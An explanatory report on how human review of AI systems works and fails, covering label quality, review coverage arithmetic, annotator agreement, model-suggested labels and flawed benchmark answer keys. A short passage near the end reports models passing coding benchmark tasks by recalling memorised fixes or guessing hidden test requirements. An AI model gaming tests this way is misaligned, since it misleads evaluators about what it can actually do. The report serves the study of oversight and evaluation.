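# Human review of AI data labels, outputs and audits: what it catches and where it fails

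## Where people check AI systems, and how to measure what a check catches

Human review of an AI system means that people check the data the system learns from, the outputs it produces, or the records of how it has behaved in use. Developers depend on it, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy rules in EU institutions, defines human oversight as at least one person monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The EDPS also warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes. How much a check adds depends on how many errors it catches, and can be calculated from a few rates.

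Most current AI systems learn from examples. During training, developers run a model on many examples and adjust its internal numbers when it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as broad training on a very large general dataset, then narrower training for a particular use, for instance on radiological images. To test the model, developers keep back a test set, which is a set of examples the model has not trained on, and an answer key, which contains the answers the test treats as correct. Many models also learn from people who compare two or more outputs and choose the best one. Developers use the record of those choices, called preference data, to reward the kind of output people preferred.

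### One system through four stages

Some software drafts radiology reports by analysing a chest X-ray and writing the text that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. In June 2026, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, in Imaging Technology News, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted this designation to Aidoc's First Read. A company statement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), announced the same status for a rival in November. The designation speeds up the agency's review but is not an approval.

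People first check this system during labelling. A radiologist looks at an X-ray, perhaps along with a colleague's earlier report on it, and records what the image shows. The radiologist can change only the label, which the developer's data team then puts into the training data or the answer key. An error in the training data teaches the model something false, while an error in the answer key makes a correct draft look wrong. *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (Peng, 2025) notes that few medical imaging datasets contain expert-classified observations that developers can reuse for training or testing. Developers who fill such gaps with model output run into model collapse, in which rare cases disappear from later models' output.

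Output evaluation comes next, usually before release. In the user study in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists rated each report as 1 (clinically significant errors), 2 (only insignificant errors) or 3 (acceptable as written). They ignored style and counted missing sentences separately from those that needed correction. Such an evaluator sees the image and the draft, and can score the draft but not edit it. The developer then decides whether to release the model or train it further.

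Once a hospital installs the system, the reporting radiologist sees the draft beside the image and can edit, discard or sign it. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) recommends that draft text stay editable until sign-off and show its origin, so that the radiologist can tell a confirmed measurement from a sentence the model supplied. A radiologist who finds an error can fix it immediately for that patient. But seeing the machine's answer first invites automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output, or the lack of one, in place of one's own check. The correction also doesn't help later patients unless someone else learns of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes this real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers monitor alert rates, clusters of overrides and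 incident reports over weeks or months. This group acts too late to correct individual reports before they are used, but it can retrain the model, limit it to certain patients or suspend it.

Compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators audit AI systems to hold them to a standard. They read logs, certification records and adverse event reports, and may re-examine a sample of old cases, but they do not edit individual reports. According to Gaube and colleagues, their powers include ordering retraining, restricting use and withdrawing certification. Some reviewers have no such powers. When the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied, and the EDPS treats the case as oversight in name only.

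The stages also differ in whether reviewers approve each item or watch aggregates, which matters for the arithmetic below. Strictly, human-in-the-loop means that a person must label, judge or approve something before the process continues, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also includes data labelling in the term. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts it with "on the loop", where a person monitors and steps in on exceptions, and "over the loop", where a person sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Item-by-item approval gives the most control but is the slowest, and reviewers start rubber-stamping when volume rises. Reviewers who watch aggregates can handle any volume but notice harm to an individual late. For AI agents, which are systems that carry out long chains of actions, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research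 Priorities* (2026) describes approval of every action as impossible and lists approval checkpoints, monitoring and batch review as separate modes.

Reviewing individual reports and analysing monthly results catch different errors, so neither can replace the other. If a model that drafts radiology reports misses rib fractures slightly more often in elderly patients, no single radiologist will read enough of those cases to notice, but a monthly breakdown by age might show it. A monthly average won't reveal a single missed haemorrhage, which a radiologist reviewing that scan could catch.

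### The share of errors that escapes

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, missing an error or flagging a correct item. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose analysing oversight in these terms, using signal detection theory from the psychology of perception. Four rates describe most of what happens in a review. The base rate is the share of items under review that contain errors. Coverage is the share of all items that reaches a reviewer. The detection rate, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags.

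Write e for the error rate across all outputs, c for coverage and d for the detection rate. If reviewers draw their items at random, they see a share c of the errors and flag a share d of those. Review therefore removes a share cd of the errors, and the share of all outputs that is wrong and gets through is

e(1 − cd)

Suppose the system drafts 10,000 reports and 200 of them are wrong, so e is 0.02. Reviewers check a random quarter of the reports, which includes about 50 of the wrong ones, and catch 60% of those, or 30. The other 170 escape, which is an error rate of 0.02 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.017. The check therefore stops 15% of all errors, even though reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the reports they check.

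| Coverage | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 30 | 170 |
| 25% | 100% | 50 | 150 |
| 50% | 60% | 60 | 140 |
| 100% | 60% | 120 | 80 |

Flawless reviewers who read only a quarter of the reports let 150 errors through, more than mediocre reviewers who read half. The last row probably understates how many errors get through, because it is based on the assumption that reviewers who read four times as much will catch the same share.

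The formula also assumes that reports are selected for review at random. If software sends suspicious reports to reviewers instead, c must be the share of errors that reaches them. This may be far higher than the share of reports they receive, or lower if the software misses the errors that matter. The formula further assumes that every flagged error gets fixed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on the US food assistance programme, models flagging and correction separately. In its baseline, AI flags 80% of detectable errors and human reviewers successfully correct 80% of the real errors among the flags, so 64% of detectable errors get corrected.

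Factory inspectors have long used a similar calculation, but they let a sample decide what happens to the whole batch. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example in which inspectors test 52 items from a batch of 10,000. They accept the batch if no more than three are defective, and otherwise inspect every item and replace the bad ones. When 3% of incoming items are defective, 93% of batches pass, and about 2.8% of outgoing items are still defective. When 12% are defective, most batches fail and are fully inspected, so only 1.4% of outgoing items are defective. Checking a small sample of draft reports may likewise be good at exposing a disastrous software update but do almost nothing to reduce a steady 3% error rate.

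### False alarms and the reviewer's threshold

The detection rate on its own is easy to inflate, since a reviewer who flags every report catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that tests of people who check AI-assisted work reward suspicion if they score only the errors caught.

If the reviewers in the earlier example of 2,500 reports, 50 of them wrong, have a false alarm rate of 4%, they flag 30 real errors and 98 of the 2,450 correct reports, so fewer than one flag in four is right. If the base rate of errors were 10% instead of 2%, the same reviewers would flag 150 real errors and 90 correct reports, and most flags would be right. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, but errors are more common in the second. The share of correct flags is therefore weak evidence of a reviewer's skill unless the base rate is also known.

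Signal detection theory separates how well a reviewer tells good from bad from how readily the reviewer flags. Let H be the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, and let z turn a rate into a position on the standard bell curve (z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1). Then

discrimination, d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Researchers also call d′ "sensitivity", which is easy to confuse with the medical use of that word for the detection rate. With H at 60% and F at 4%, d′ is about 2.0 and the criterion is about 0.75, where a positive value means a reluctance to flag. A reviewer with the same d′ but a neutral criterion of zero would catch about 84% of errors and wrongly flag about 16% of correct reports. On the same pile, that reviewer would catch 12 more errors and raise about 290 more false alarms.

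Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets the threshold by weighing the miss rate times the harm of a miss against the false alarm rate times the harm of a false alarm. In the radiology example, the reviewer who flags more readily is worth having only if a missed error does more than about 24 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is surely true of a missed haemorrhage, but it may not be true of a misspelt drug name in the patient's history.

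Everyday records can't provide the detection rate these measurements need, because nobody has a list of the errors that reviewers missed. A common way to estimate it is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends doing this repeatedly, and also comparing how often reviewers override the machine with the machine's measured error rate, because a person who never overrides a system known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. Small trials can make reviewers look better than they are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* corrects for this by adding 0.5 to the number of errors found and 1 to the number planted, so a reviewer who finds five out of five scores 5.5 out of 6, or 92%, instead of 100%.

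### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If each reviewer catches 70% of errors and their misses are independent, two reviewers will both miss 9% of errors (30% × 30%), and three will all miss 2.7%.

Now suppose that 20% of errors are invisible to both reviewers, perhaps because the abnormalities lie in a part of the image that radiologists seldom examine, and that each reviewer catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% of all errors (0.8 × 87.5%), so testing them one at a time would not distinguish this case from the previous one. Together they miss the invisible 20% plus another 1.25% (0.8 × 12.5% × 12.5%), or about 21%. A third such reviewer would lower this to 20.2%, and adding more could not lower it below 20%.

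Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the general form. With a share γ of errors that everyone misses for a common reason, and a chance q that any one reviewer misses one of the others, the share that escapes k reviewers is

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

They built the model for AI auditors that share components with the system under audit, but the same calculation applies to any group of reviewers who share a blind spot. They also use a formula from survey sampling to convert a number of correlated reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones. The pair above, whose misses have a correlation of about 0.58, is equivalent to about 1.3 independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation could raise that to at most about 1.7.

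Reviewers can share blind spots even when they work independently. Software engineers found the same problem when they had separate teams write the same program to improve reliability. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, 27 independently written versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Later theory attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone. Similarly, a faint fracture behind the heart that is hard for one radiologist to see is also hard for a second.

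Shared definitions cause the same problem. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes a comparison of two satellite catalogues in which two separate programs computed seven published counts and agreed on all of them, but three were wrong. Both programs gave 932 for a count that a later check put at 220, because they used the same mistaken reading of the source's status codes. This single incident doesn't show how often such checks fail, but two radiologists who label images using the same faulty guideline could also agree on wrong labels, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

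A second reviewer can catch more errors by checking new reports than by rereading ones already checked. In the earlier example, a quarter of the reports held 50 errors, and one reviewer with a 70% detection rate catches 35. A second reviewer who rereads the same quarter raises the total to about 45 if the two are independent, and to about 39 if they share the blind spot. Checking a different quarter instead raises it to 70. Rereading makes more sense when every item already gets one check, and it is then more useful if the second check works differently from the first. In the SNAP simulation, even perfect AI detection of the detectable errors brought only 21 jurisdictions to their target when reviewers looked only at the AI's flags. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in cases the AI did not flag, raised the number to 27.

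## How data labelling turns human judgements into labels

Most data labelling projects collect judgements from several people, called annotators, and combine them. This keeps one person's mistakes and habits from going straight into the dataset, as they would if a single radiologist labelled 10,000 chest X-rays. Projects usually write guidelines, choose annotators, collect several labels for each item, mix in some items with known answers, and combine the labels for each item into one, but some kinds of error survive all of these steps.

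### From guidelines to a finished label

Guidelines define the categories and settle borderline cases, such as whether a healed rib fracture counts as a fracture. Their wording makes a large difference to accuracy. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people decide whether 100 photographed building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users. Participants who read explicit rules, for instance that a doorstep of up to 2 cm was acceptable and that a ramp needed a handrail, labelled 85.6% of the images correctly. Those who read only that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help labelled 74.9% correctly. A version of the rules that left out the height limit and the handrail produced 76.8%, so most of the gain came from those details.

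The answer key in this experiment came from a researcher who had labelled the images by the same explicit rules. Participants with the vague instruction were marked wrong for accepting a ramp without a handrail, though they had not been told about handrails. The experiment shows that clear rules bring annotators into line with the person who wrote them. If the handrail rule were a mistake, the annotators who followed the rules most carefully would repeat it most consistently. To find such a mistake, a developer needs evidence from outside the guidelines, such as, in medical labelling, a CT scan of the same patient.

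Developers choose annotators by their qualifications, a trial task or their record on a platform, which keeps out people who lack the skill or don't try. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and language models can tell whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers had to exclude 23 of the 41 crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks through online platforms). Because all 41 had to be paid, the cost of 100 usable examples rose from about $41 to $93, compared with $69 for local students. Screening also works only if the person who passed it does the work, and AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar companies.

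Several annotators then label each item without seeing one another's answers. Comparing their labels will reveal when one of them clicked the wrong button, but not when they all share a misconception.

To catch careless annotators, developers hide questions with known answers among the real ones. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, took theirs from a pilot, choosing questions on which nearly everyone had agreed. Each annotator later saw two of them among 20 real items, and the failure rate was 11.6%. Such questions expose people who aren't reading, but they are easy by design and show little about skill on hard cases. Two is also very few, since someone guessing at yes-or-no questions gets both right a quarter of the time, but gets ten right only about once in a thousand. With ten questions, however, a careful annotator who is right 90% of the time will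 miss at least one about 65% of the time, so a developer who dismisses people for a single mistake will lose most of its good annotators.

In the last step, adjudication, an expert decides the labels for items that annotators disagreed about. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what a sentence reveals about its speaker, an expert reviewed disputed examples and refined the guidelines. Judged by the expert's labels, the original annotators' precision, the share of the labels they applied that were correct, exceeded 0.9 for eight of the nine labels. But their recall, or detection rate, the share of the correct labels that they applied, was often only about 0.5. For example, they missed that a person who complains in Italian that a dish doesn't look vegetarian is probably a vegetarian. These figures come from disputed examples, so the annotators probably did better on the whole collection.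 Still, an expert who sees only disputes can't correct an item that every annotator got wrong in the same way. Sending the expert a random sample of unanimous items as well would expose some of these errors.

### Pay, time and expertise

Paying for accuracy helped a little in the wheelchair experiment. Half the participants could earn £3 on top of a £4.50 base if eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right. They spent 27% longer on each image than the others but were only two percentage points more accurate (80.1% against 78.2%), and the difference was statistically significant only among people who had the full rules. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found no consistent effect from a bonus when 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. The bonus was £0.75 and went only to the top 10%, so many participants may not have thought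 it worth the extra effort. A plausible reading of both results is that bonuses increase effort, and that effort improves accuracy mainly when people know what they are looking for.

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, reviews evidence that flat rates reward speed over accuracy and leave careful annotators with very low hourly earnings. It recommends fair hourly rates based on how long the work actually takes, with higher pay for harder items. Strict limits on viewing time also reduce performance, and long sessions without breaks make answers more erratic. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the conditions US data workers face.

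The evidence on expertise is weaker. In the wheelchair experiment, a university degree was associated with about three points more accuracy and previous annotation work with about two, compared with 13 for explicit rules. In the pronoun study's pilot, local students were right 80.8% of the time and crowd workers who called themselves English experts were right 68.5% of the time, but the pilot was too small to rule out chance.

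Knowledge seems to matter most when an error is conceptual. Participants in the greenhouse gas experiment caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, even though every screen showed those rules. Context can make up for some missing knowledge. In *Why They Link* (2026), workers who labelled people's reasons for putting links in tweets were more accurate but slower when they could also read part of the surrounding thread.

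### Agreement beyond chance

Since nobody knows the true labels in advance, developers often judge a dataset by how much its annotators agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be very misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose two radiologists each mark 5% of 1,000 X-rays as showing a fracture, and give the same answer on 92% of them. They both marked a fracture on only 10 X-rays, and disagreed on 80.

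| | B marks a fracture | B marks none |
|---|---|---|
| A marks a fracture | 10 | 40 |
| A marks none | 40 | 910 |

At least one of them marked 90 X-rays, and they agreed on just 10 of those. Nearly all their agreement comes from images where neither saw anything. Cohen's kappa allows for this by asking how often they would agree by chance. Two people who marked a random 5% each, without looking, would both say yes on 0.05 × 0.05 of the images and both say no on 0.95 × 0.95, for a total of 90.5%. Kappa is the agreement achieved above that level, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

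κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both radiologists had marked half the X-rays, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. The tweet labels in *Why They Link* had a similar problem. Workers reached high consensus on 77.5% of tweets, but Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for more than two annotators, was only 0.216.

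Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, the radiologists disagree on 8% of images and would disagree on about 9.5% by chance, so alpha is also about 0.16. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of annotators, even if each has labelled only some of the items, and can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. If annotators rate severity from 1 to 4 and the developer squares the differences, a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2.

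### Majority voting

The simplest way to combine labels is to take the majority. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%) or when all three do (0.1%). The majority's error rate is therefore 2.8%, less than a third of a single annotator's 10%.

Majority voting corrects fewer errors when annotators make the same mistakes, just as a second reviewer catches fewer errors when both reviewers share them. Suppose 5% of the X-rays mislead everyone, and each annotator errs independently on about 5.3% of the rest. Each annotator is 90% accurate overall, but the majority of three is wrong on 5.8% of images, and adding annotators cannot bring that below 5%. Any two annotators agree on 91% of images, compared with 82% if all their errors were independent, so a developer who judged the datasets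 by agreement would choose the less accurate one.

Majority voting also lowers accuracy wherever a typical annotator is more likely to be wrong than right. If reviewers each catch 31% of errors, as they did with the conceptual errors in the greenhouse gas tables, and their misses are independent, a majority of three catches only 23% and a majority of five 18%. Rare categories are at particular risk because annotators easily overlook them, as the low recall in *WhoSaidIt* suggests. Keeping a label when at least one of three annotators applies it would raise detection from 23% to 67% in this example. It would also produce more false alarms, which an adjudicator can then sort out.

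### Estimating annotators' errors and the labels together

A majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a method for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a workhorse of crowdsourcing. The method describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true label. An annotator who often mistakes old fractures for new ones but never the reverse has a different matrix from one who errs at random.

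Given those tables, the method can calculate how likely each label is. Suppose 5% of X-rays show a fracture. Annotator A marks 90% of real fractures, B and C each mark only 40%, and all three wrongly mark 1% of clean images. On one X-ray, A marks a fracture and the other two don't. The probability that an X-ray has a fracture and gets these marks is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0162. The probability that it is clean and gets these marks is 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0093. The probability of a fracture given these marks is therefore 0.0162 / (0.0162 + 0.0093), or about 64%, despite the majority vote, because B and C miss so many fractures that an unmarked image from them is only weak evidence that there is none.

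In practice the developer knows neither the tables nor the true labels. The algorithm starts from a rough guess, often the majority vote, and alternates between two calculations:

1. It computes the probability of each possible label for every item, as above, from the current error rates and the current estimate of how common each label is.
2. It re-estimates those rates from the probabilities. A's detection rate, for example, is the sum of the fracture probabilities of the X-rays A marked, divided by the sum for all the X-rays A labelled.

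The method stops when the numbers no longer change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) applies it to labels from language models and says it beats majority voting when annotators have different error patterns.

The method assumes that annotators' errors are independent among items with the same true label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. If B and C have both learned to ignore hairline fractures, the algorithm treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and counts A's correct marks as false alarms. Setting the labels for some items using better evidence, such as CT scans, can reduce these errors.

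Rare categories cause trouble here too. With ten categories the algorithm must estimate 90 separate rates per annotator, and someone who has labelled 200 images may have met the rarest category once or twice. The basic model also ignores how hard each item is, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. An extension called GLAD makes the chance of a correct label depend on the annotator's ability α multiplied by the item's easiness β:

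P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% when the easiness is 0.1. Disagreement about a hard item, such as a faint fracture, therefore counts less against the people who labelled it.

### When disagreement is information

So far every item has had one correct label. A rib is either broken or not, even if the X-ray is unclear. But whether a joke is sexist may have no single correct answer, in which case two careful people can disagree without either making a mistake.

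*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism labels across Arabic dialects, cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that people continued to disagree about whether one sentence follows from another as researchers collected more ratings. This suggests that the disagreement did not come only from random slips. Annotators also disagreed on over 30% of examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases, according to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

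Developers need to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart because they call for different responses. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines as noise, which developers should fix, and disagreement that comes from annotators' beliefs and experience as signal, which they should record. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) builds the distinction into a statistical model that separates what each annotator believes the right label is from how reliably they express that belief. Developers can test for the difference by giving annotators the same items again some weeks later. Annotators who change their answers were probably unsure or careless, while those who repeatedly differ from the others in the same way probably read the items differently.

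A majority vote can remove minority judgements from the labels. If 30% of readers find a joke offensive, a random panel of three will label it offensive about 22% of the time, and a panel of five about 16%. Across many such jokes, a model would learn from mostly "not offensive" labels, which don't record that three in ten readers objected. Small groups may not be on the panel. When speakers of a dialect make up 5% of annotators, about 86% of random three-person panels will include none of them.

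Soft labels avoid part of this loss by storing the proportions, such as 70% to 30%, instead of only the winning answer. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) argues for testing models against these proportions in subjective domains such as hate speech, and for scoring disputed and undisputed items separately. Soft labels need more annotators, since three people can only produce proportions in thirds, and they preserve careless answers along with thoughtful ones. They are also less suited to questions with a factual answer, such as whether a bone is fractured, because a 70–30 split there measures doubt and someone still has to find out which group is right.

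### Labels that start as AI suggestions

Many developers now have a model propose labels and pay people to correct them. They do this mainly to save time, but the savings vary widely. In a small test for *AnnoABSA* (2026), a tool for labelling what reviewers praise or criticise, suggestions cut the average time per example by 30%, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. The same paper cites savings of 36% for labelling X-rays and 73% for labelling propaganda in tweets. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found only a small saving in a detailed linguistic task, where annotators had to edit many of the suggestions.

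Schroeder and colleagues found that label suggestions from GPT-4 did not save crowd workers time. The workers labelled themes in 200 quotations from New Yorkers' conversations about COVID-19, with five people per quotation, and some of them saw GPT-4's suggestions. Unaided workers took 54 seconds per item and assisted workers took between 66 and 79, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain part of the difference. Assisted workers reported more confidence in their answers.

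The annotators' labels also moved closer to the model's. The majority label matched 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on how the interface presented them. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, went from rare (4 occurrences) to common (19). Agreement among all five annotators on the model's labels rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance, so a developer tracking agreement would have seen an apparent improvement.

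When the researchers used the assisted labels as an answer key, GPT-4's score on a measure that combines precision and recall rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The model was the same, but its suggestions had shaped the key. It is unclear whether the labels got worse, because these themes have no agreed correct answers and some suggestions may have reminded people of something they had missed. But a key shaped by the model's suggestions can't serve as independent evidence of its accuracy.

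A quick check can easily miss such a shift. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labelled the emotional content of texts, first with a model's labels visible and then without them. Agreement fell only slightly without the labels, but the work took about 50% longer, so the study kept them visible. With two annotators and an initial batch of 40 texts, a modest pull towards the model would be hard to see. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement overstates quality when annotators have all seen the same suggestions.

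The greenhouse gas experiment measured accuracy better because it had an expert answer key. The researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves to control the errors. When participants who rejected a suggestion also had to type in the correct value, they rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, a sign of automation bias. Because every participant saw suggestions, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

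In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators recorded their own labels before seeing the model's, which kept their judgement independent and still let them use the model's labels to find omissions. This order makes sense when people apply labels correctly but overlook many cases. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for historical documents, shows reviewers two conflicting answers so that they have no single suggestion to accept. However, an error that appears in both answers creates no conflict for reviewers to notice. Another common method sends reviewers only the items on which the model is least confident. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites cost reductions of 50% to 96% from this approach, but reviewers never see the mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

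### Annotators who secretly use AI

Annotators can also use an AI model without telling anyone. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using a purpose-built text classifier and records of typing and pasting, they estimated that workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The sample was only 46 summaries from 44 workers, and the task was tedious for people and easy for a language model.

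More recent figures for AI use depend heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in mid-2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk as likely AI users, based on copying, pasting and participants' own admissions, but could not confirm individual cases. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use.

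The problem also occurs outside academic surveys. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

Like human reviewers, AI-text detectors raise false alarms. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked four language models to identify AI-written survey answers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrongly flagged over 40% of answers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 6% of those answers and about 31% of answers from 2023 and 2024. If it caught every AI-written answer and its false alarm rate stayed the same, about 26% of the later answers would be AI-written. If it missed some, the share would be higher.

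Other warning signs are no more dependable. Nearly two-thirds of the researchers who had noticed AI use cited unusually fast completion as a sign. But suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than other participants, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk appeared to reduce AI use, but 29% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" to an open question.

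All these studies measured written answers, but labelling often requires only a click, which leaves no text to analyse and no paste to record. Hidden test items offer little protection either, because a model can answer easy questions with known answers as well as a person can. Secret use of models also removes the independence that voting relies on. If a third of annotators copy their answers from the same model, at least two members of a random panel of three will do so about 26% of the time, and the majority label for those items will be the model's answer.

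## Wrong answers in published test sets and how re-review finds them

Errors that survive labelling can end up in a test set's answer key. Developers publish many test sets as benchmarks for comparing models and seldom revise the answers after release. People have usually checked the questions once already, so re-checking a benchmark shows what one round of human review misses.

### What the first round left behind

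In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues found wrong labels in ten popular benchmarks. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, credit them with showing that even a small share of wrong labels can distort model rankings. In a later project, MMLU-Redux, 14 experts re-checked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The researchers estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contained errors.

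Newer and harder benchmarks have had more thorough reviews but seem to contain more faults. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) describe how they made Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors tried their questions on several leading models, and only those the models failed went forward. About 13,000 questions got through, from more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, and organisers and experts approved a final set, of which 2,500 questions are public.

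FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used one of its agents and outside experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It found that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the official answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature supported about half the answers and left about a fifth open to interpretation. HLE's organisers then checked biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, so part of the gap between the two estimates comes from the rule for calling a question faulty.

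*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions, kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Not all of the other 73% had wrong answers. Some revisions fixed an ambiguous question, and many uncertain questions needed expertise the team lacked. But eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original wording or answer was wrong.

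Programming benchmarks usually replace an answer key with tests, which are short programs that run the model's code and check the results. SWE-bench takes its problems from bug reports in 12 open-source projects, and its tests from the fixes for those bugs. OpenAI built a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and then keeping 500.

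OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of faulty tests, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team re-checked every flag. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). At least 16% of the whole benchmark was therefore faulty, even though three experts had already reviewed every problem.

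The other reason was contamination: models had seen the problems or solutions during training. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, the software version that had introduced it.

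OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, leaving 482 that were not. The best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), so it must have passed at least 105 of the tasks marked broken. Faulty tests can raise scores as well as lower them, because some were too weak to catch incomplete fixes and a model can also guess or remember what a hidden test requires.

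### Why experts missed the faults

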